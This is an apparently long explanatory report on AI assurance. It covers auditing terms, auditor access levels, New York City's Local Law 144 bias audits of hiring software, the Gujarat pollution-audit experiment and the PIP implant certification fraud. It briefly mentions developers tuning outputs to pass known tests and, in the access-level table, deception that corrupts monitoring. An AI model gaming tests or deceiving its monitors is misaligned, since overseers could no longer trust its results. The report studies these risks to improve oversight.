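# AI Assurance Markets: Testing and Auditing AI Systems for Conformity with Standards

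## What AI assurance is and who checks whom

AI assurance is the work of measuring an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated requirements and reporting the result to people who have to rely on it. Those people may be buyers, regulators, insurers, investors, or members of the public who are affected by the system but have no say in it. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and similar work has long been done in product safety and cyber security. AI assurance now has a commercial market too. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British market alone at more than 500.

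An employer thinking of buying a CV-screening tool, software that scores job applications and passes the best on to a recruiter, can watch a demonstration. That will not reveal whether the tool marks down women, or people over fifty, across ten thousand applications. The vendor may know but has a reason to keep quiet, and the rejected applicant knows least of all. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, divided this difficulty into an information problem, which is finding reliable evidence on whether the system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is getting that evidence to users in a form they can act on.

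### The terms

People in AI assurance use its terms loosely. The accounting firm EY, which sells assessments of AI systems, notes in *AI assessments* that policy texts sometimes use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and that some writers stretch "audit" to cover investigative journalism. The older business of testing and certifying goods has a more settled vocabulary, set out in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

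The widest term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating whether an object meets specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a claim. A test is narrower. It determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, for instance by sending a CV-screening tool 5,000 CVs and recording the scores. An audit collects evidence about the object and judges how far it meets the requirements, which must exist before the audit starts. If the object meets them, someone can issue a statement of conformity. ISO/IEC call that statement a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when an independent body does. Accreditation is one level up and confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work.

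AI researchers also use a term of their own, evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An evaluation doesn't need a requirement to measure against. For example, testing a language model on a mathematics benchmark is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit only when somebody has set a passing score.

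Assessments are also classified by who performs them. A vendor testing its own tool is conducting a first-party assessment, as is a consultant working on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A large employer that tests the tool before buying it is conducting a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also count regulators who enforce product laws as second parties, since they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees can still be a third party. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome.

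### From the law to the certificate, and back to the regulator

For the screening tool, the chain starts with a legal requirement, such as a law that forbids employers to discriminate by sex or race. The vendor's customers want a tool that lets them comply, but an engineer can't work out from a general prohibition how many CVs to test or how large a gap between groups is too large.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) matches different kinds of technical standard to the parts of a bias audit. Terminology standards define "bias". Measurement standards, such as ISO/IEC TR 24027, supply methods and metrics for measuring it. Management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, describe the processes a responsible organisation should have. Performance standards should set how much bias is acceptable. The guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In the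 European Union, a provider who meets some standards gains a presumption of conformity with the law they cover.

To assess the tool, a laboratory might feed it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and record the scores. An auditor compares the scores with the limits in the standard and may also read the vendor's records on how it chose the training data. A certification body then reviews the findings, decides whether the tool meets the standard, and issues a certificate if it does. The certificate applies only within its stated scope, so one for version 3 of the tool, screening English-language applications for office jobs, does not cover version 4 or warehouse jobs. ISO/IEC also note that a certificate does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

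The employer now has to trust the certification body, which it has probably never heard of. Accreditation, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called "checking the checkers", is meant to give the employer grounds for that trust. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada examine whether the certifier has the skill to assess screening tools and does so impartially and consistently, but they do not certify the tools themselves.

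A regulator supervises the whole arrangement by interpreting the law, inspecting some firms itself and acting on violations. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments typically leave the auditing to others and concentrate on standards and enforcement. This saves public money, but a regulator may learn of a weak audit only after harm has occurred.

Auditors of AI systems often can't tell whom to question. The screening tool may run on another company's language model, and the employer may have changed the settings. The Certification Working Group, a panel of academics, companies and non-profit organisations, complained in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that AI has no agreed description of who is responsible for what across such a supply chain. Cloud computing has had one since 2011, from the US standards agency NIST.

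### What the assessor looks at, and how far in

An assessor can examine the organisation's governance, the system's documentation or the system's behaviour. Each requires different evidence, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Governance evidence consists of policies, decision records, incident logs and interviews with staff. An assessor can collect it without examining the model. It can show whether the vendor has someone responsible for bias and whether that person can stop a release, but not whether the tool is biased. Management system certificates fall into this category, and the Certification Working Group warns that people often mistake them for product certificates.

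Documentation is the technical file, which covers the system's design, training data, intended use and the vendor's own test results. An assessor can check the file for gaps and contradictions, but she has to trust the vendor's results unless she repeats some of the tests.

How well an assessor can test a system's behaviour, meaning what it does when someone uses it, depends partly on the assessor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind each answer. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the assessor retrain it to look for dormant capabilities. Outside-the-box access covers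 surrounding material, such as source code, training data and internal test results, which an assessor with white-box access may not see.

How much access auditors need is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works on any type of model, and gives results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Google went further in 2021 when it lobbied the EU on its draft AI law, saying there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They answer that black-box tests can't cover all possible inputs, so assessors mostly find the faults they thought to look for. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still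 have biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the fault.

Whether black-box testing is enough for the screening tool depends on the claim being checked. It can support the claim that the tool gave these groups similar scores on these 5,000 CVs, but not the claim that the tool does not use sex as a factor. The scores apply to real applicants only if employers use the same version that was tested, which an assessor with only a login cannot confirm.

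Giving auditors access also costs money and exposes secrets. The UK government reports that firms under audit may withhold information on grounds of commercial confidentiality, or because they fear weakening their own security. Brundage and colleagues have tried to grade the value of an audit on a scale based on how much the auditor saw. The scale shows the trade-off between giving auditors more access and limiting cost and disclosure. They considered only developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so their cost figures are far above what a bias test should cost. Many of them also work for organisations that assess AI or would gain from more auditing.

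| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; internal records; staff interviews | Systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
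| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | Evasion methods nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached only the first level, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

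### Why a kettle is easier

Much of the reasoning that lets a laboratory certify a kettle fails for AI. A laboratory can certify a kettle because the kettle doesn't change. The laboratory boils water in it, measures the temperature of the handle, checks the insulation, and can reasonably expect the next ten thousand kettles from the same production line to perform the same way.

An AI system's outputs can vary. A tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently on Monday and on Tuesday, so a test gives a rate with a margin of error rather than the simple pass a kettle might get. Behaviour also depends on context. The vendor may have tested the tool on applications for nursing posts in one country, while the customer is hiring programmers in another. The Certification Working Group says this problem is acute for ready-made models, because the people who trained them had no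 connection with the setting where they are used.

Updates can also change the results, even when the model stays the same, because the vendor may rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new data source. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding, with continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest. For the near term, the Certification Working Group proposes the more modest approach of assessing the process and the likely impact, and keeping the system under surveillance. This helps to explain the appeal of management-system certificates. An organisation's procedures change more slowly than its software, so a certificate for them stays accurate for longer, but it covers the procedures rather than the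 AI system itself.

The last difficulty, which would remain even if the software never changed, is that many requirements have no agreed measure. Fairness is the standard example. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 100 of the men and 75 of the women meet its requirements. A screening tool passes on 80 men and 60 women, all of them qualified. It has picked 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, but 40% of all the men and 30% of all the women, so a woman's chance of selection is three quarters of a man's. An auditor who compares qualified applicants reports no disparity, while one who compares all applicants reports a large one, and neither has made an error. More testing will not settle which measure should count. The Certification Working Group argues that governments have to make such choices, because standards committees lack the legitimacy to decide what a society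 wants from AI.

### Who pays, and who believes it

Buyers who cannot see quality will not pay extra for it. A careful vendor, whose work costs more, then loses business to a careless one that makes the same claims for less. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in the market for advanced AI unless outsiders can verify what developers say. A credible certificate would let the careful vendor prove that its claims are true.

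The buyer of an audit cannot see its quality. The UK government concedes that the quality of assurance services sold in Britain is unclear. The assessed firm usually pays. It picks the assessor, negotiates the terms and decides whether to rehire it the next year, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but they recommend none yet because there is so little evidence on how these work. Most of the existing evidence comes from older audit markets, such as pollution control.

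The price of a certificate depends on how much the people relying on it think it is worth. If employers treat every certificate alike, the vendor of the screening tool will buy the cheapest and easiest one. If they ignore certificates altogether, the vendor will buy none, and assessors will have little reason to invest in better methods. In 2024, the Certification Working Group found that demand was already too weak to justify this investment, which was holding the market back. The group wanted governments to create demand through regulation and their own purchasing.

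## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use certain hiring software, which can include CV-screening tools, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls this the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Outsiders can use the published summaries to check what the requirement has produced.

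### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially" after two rounds of public comment. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer who treats the score as one of several equal factors.

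According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, the law covers jobs based in a New York City office at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to such an office, and jobs filled through an employment agency located in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, but not to searching a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

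Employers must have their hiring tools audited, even though most rent them from a vendor and have no access to the model. The auditor must at least calculate how the tool treats men and women, each racial and ethnic group that large US employers already report to the federal government, and each combination of sex and race. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve or list auditors, so New York has no equivalent of accreditation.

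The employer must then post a summary on the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

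The law sets no pass mark, and DCWP tells employers that it "does not require any specific actions" when an audit suggests that a tool disadvantages some group. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

### The arithmetic

The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The calculation includes all applicants, qualified or not.

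Some tools only give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample, and computes the ratio in the same way.

Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls this only a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't prove or disprove discrimination. The four-fifths rule does not appear in Local Law 144. In one of the sample audits in DCWP's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The sample contains only 12 Asian women, three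 of whom scored above the median, so chance could have changed the ratio substantially. An employer with that result complies with Local Law 144 once it posts the table and sends the notices.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, which is a further problem. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, the tool screened 40 applicants of unrecorded sex and advanced 10 of them.

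| Who the 40 applicants were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50/100 = 50% | 50/140 = 35.7% | 0.71 |
| All men | 60/140 = 42.9% | 40/100 = 40% | 0.93 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 30 women | 60/110 = 54.5% | 40/130 = 30.8% | 0.56 |
| The 10 who advanced were women, the other 30 men | 50/130 = 38.5% | 50/110 = 45.5% | 1.00 |

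The published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.80. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1, so a reader could not tell whether the tool met the four-fifths rule.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

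Numbers this small make it look as if many employers are disobeying the law. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Hilke Schellmann, who has written a book about hiring algorithms, took a similarly small count as a likely sign of low compliance and said the law "has no teeth".

Wright and colleagues think that outsiders who find no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use automated hiring software at all. It may use such software but have decided that the law does not cover it, still be looking for an auditor, or never have heard of the law. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted it where applicants don't look. They call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers who visibly comply, but they can't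 calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers use a covered tool.

The definition of "substantially assist" causes much of the trouble. Two companies can run the same model on the same kind of applicants, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other criterion needs an audit. Applicants cannot see that weight. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on behalf of the researchers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

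Employers also appear to hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues do not call this proof, but selective publication would produce this pattern.

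Their explanation is that publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while hiding it risks only a city fine. Fines for one violation a day at the top rate come to $547,500 a year, and they argue that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. The federal settlement they cite, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023, was for $365,000, so the difference in financial risk is smaller than they suggest if the city fines at the maximum, but large if it rarely fines anyone.

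### What the posted audits measure

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. Between July 2023 and early November 2024, the team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the figure of nine in 386 is a share of ratios. An audit that fills in every group in the city's sample table reports 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2% chance of falling below 0.8, more than a third of audits would contain at least one ratio below that level. The later and larger collection also includes audits that the Cornell students could not have seen. Every low ratio in the 116 audits came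 from a comparison by race, either alone or combined with sex.

Missing data made even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. An audit has to include the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them advanced, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change if anywhere from none to all of them had advanced. In the example above, if all 40 unknown applicants were women and the men's rate stayed at 50%, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.57 (40 of 140 women advancing) or as high as 1.14 (80 of 140).

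If all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, since people who decline to give their race may differ from people who give it. An audit that reports a ratio of 0.85 may therefore not have established that the true ratio is above 0.8, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased. DCWP forbids auditors from filling the gap by guessing sex or race from other information.

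When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool. They also found test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

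Real data can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women advance at a small company, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. At a large company, 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women advance. The pooled figures are 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The small company may post that ratio as its own audit result if it contributed its records, even if the two companies hire for different kinds of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of the results. Pooling is a lawful explanation, but readers of those reports can't tell how much of the data comes from each company's own hiring.

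The scoring rate has a different weakness because employers seldom use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at 0.25 times the rate of men. An auditor who calculates only what the rule requires will miss this disparity.

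Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave passing grades even to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may not have published the audits their tools failed.

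### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits local government agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It concluded that enforcement had been ineffective. The most detailed account of the review is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI. DCI sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but the account agrees with those of two law firms.

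DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential violations concerning audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company can account for several of these violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

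Research by Gerchick and colleagues independently suggests that DCWP's count was too low. Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86% of the audits they studied. Some of those audits were posted by vendors, who don't have to publish the date, but the omission is still hard to reconcile with DCWP's finding of a single problem among 32 companies.

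Adding the various audit figures together would count many employers twice, because the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | October–November 2023 | Employers with a posted audit, in a sample of 391 | 18 employers, 13 different reports |
| Columbia News Service | September 2024 | Companies on a crowd-sourced tracker | 25, of which two had removed their reports |
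| Gerchick and colleagues | July 2023–November 2024 | Every report found, including vendors' own, with each year counted separately | 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits |
| State Comptroller | July 2023–June 2025 | Companies with posted audits that DCWP had reviewed | 32 companies |

The choice of companies also limits the Comptroller's comparison. All 32 had posted an audit, so they were among the employers making some effort to comply. The 17 potential violations indicate how carefully DCWP read the documents it reviewed, but they provide no information about companies that had not posted an audit.

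DCWP relied on complaints to find those companies, and it received hardly any. In September 2024 the agency told Columbia News Service that it had received none. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants usually learn that a tool exists from the employer's notice. Employers that break the law most thoroughly, by sending no notice and posting no audit, are therefore the least likely to face a complaint.

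### The city's reply and enforcement in 2026

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because applicants are in no position to complain, so DCWP would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. Yearly renewal needed attention, since Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 with a successor in 2024. DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding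 violators without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had listed.

DCWP has become much more active in 2026, though the best-known cases concern other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job-seekers illegal fees. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement under the new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff.

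Less has visibly changed under the hiring law. As late as August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, described enforcement as quiet and mentioned no penalty under the law. They warned employers not to mistake this for low risk, since DCWP could tighten its checks quickly. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

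### Metric, scope, auditors or enforcement

Enforcement is the law's best-documented failure, but it may not be the most important. If DCWP had pursued all 17 potential violations the Comptroller identified, the likely result would have been 32 complete and properly posted reports. Some of those reports could still have shown ratios far below 0.8, and employers could have kept using the tools without violating Local Law 144.

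The problem of scope is partly one of enforcement. Null compliance describes what the public can know, but an agency can learn how much weight a score carries by interviewing recruiters and watching them use the tool. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it does allow proactive enforcement. The agency would still have to examine employers one by one, and an employer could escape the law by giving another criterion equal weight. Wright and colleagues would prefer to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer does with the result. This would bring in some employers who barely look at the scores, which seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that outsiders can check.

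Most of the metric's weaknesses come from DCWP's rules rather than the law, so the agency could fix them without going back to the Council. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, calculate bounds for missing data, and explain how they combined data from different employers. They also want employers to submit every audit to a public repository, which would make missing renewals easy to spot.

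The auditors' share of the blame is harder to determine. An auditor who uses random numbers as test data has done poor work, but DCWP deliberately left the choice of test data open so that good practice could develop. Auditors also told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed, which vendors often hold. The rules let the employer or the vendor choose and pay the auditor, and the New York studies don't separate the effect of this arrangement from the effect of loose rules.

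The lack of a pass mark is the hardest problem to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary and blunt one, because employers now gain little by publishing a bad result. But they also point out that measurements become less reliable once decisions depend on them. DCWP already lets auditors restrict the data to one region or period if the summary explains why, so with a threshold of 0.8, an auditor could try different periods until one gave 0.81. A pass mark would therefore need much stricter data rules than the city has now.

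Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. At least one employer has stopped using these tools for New York jobs. That removes any bias the software introduced, but human recruiters make the decisions instead, and no law requires anyone to audit them.

Other states have been slow to copy the audits. Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 is partly modelled on New York's, but as Cunningham and Witt explain, it requires detailed notices and no bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools and fix what they find, an incentive that Local Law 144 does not offer.

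## Pollution audits and breast implants as evidence on paid auditors

Nobody has tested whether New York's bias audits would be more accurate if someone other than the employer or vendor chose and paid the auditor, but researchers have run a similar test on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. A European scandal over breast implants offers a different kind of evidence, about what a certifier can miss and who compensates the victims.

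### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Board. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false figures could lose its certificate.

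Judging by their prices, many auditors were not doing the work. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement with the Board's help in 2009 and 2010, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

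| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within two weeks or so |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how closely readings matched the repeats |

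To set second-year pay, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, so that they could average the gaps across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

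Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors appear to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

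Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and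 the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the Board. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty, whereas a bad result under New York's hiring law carries none.

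Under both the old and new rules, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, even though the Board could close them for it. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones.

### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that any would have done much alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whoever paid the fee. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Without checks, a higher fee would just increase the auditor's profit.

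The evidence on two of the elements is weaker because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the colleges had repeated one of their readings.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 the Board introduced random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee, so audited firms in Gujarat are paying for audits again but can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits under the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains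 might fade, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### How the implant maker hid its silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French breast implant maker. To sell high-risk medical devices in the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The manufacturer chooses the body, and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV had to examine the design file, audit PIP's quality system, and visit periodically to check that PIP was following it. TÜV Rheinland stresses in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants.

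PIP told TÜV that it used an approved medical gel, but it filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. It gave the auditors manufacturing instructions and batch files describing the approved gel, and hid evidence of the industrial silicone during audits. This was easier because PIP knew when the auditors were coming. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) lists eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. After the fraud came to light in 2010, the French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

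PIP left some evidence of its fraud in its purchasing records. From 2002 it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. An auditor could have noticed the shortfall by multiplying the number of implants by the gel in each one and comparing the result with PIP's purchases. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that the auditors had checked raw materials by reading purchase orders. The German courts had relied on a different account, in which TÜV never inspected business records.

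TÜV told the French court that the comparison was difficult because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and might have been using up old stock. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until 2009, so complaints would not have revealed the fraud. Old stock could explain one year of low orders, but it does not easily explain a shortfall that had begun two years earlier.

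### Whether the auditor is liable

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000 after PIP became insolvent. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the second objected that a duty to patients would extend a certifier's liability indefinitely. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

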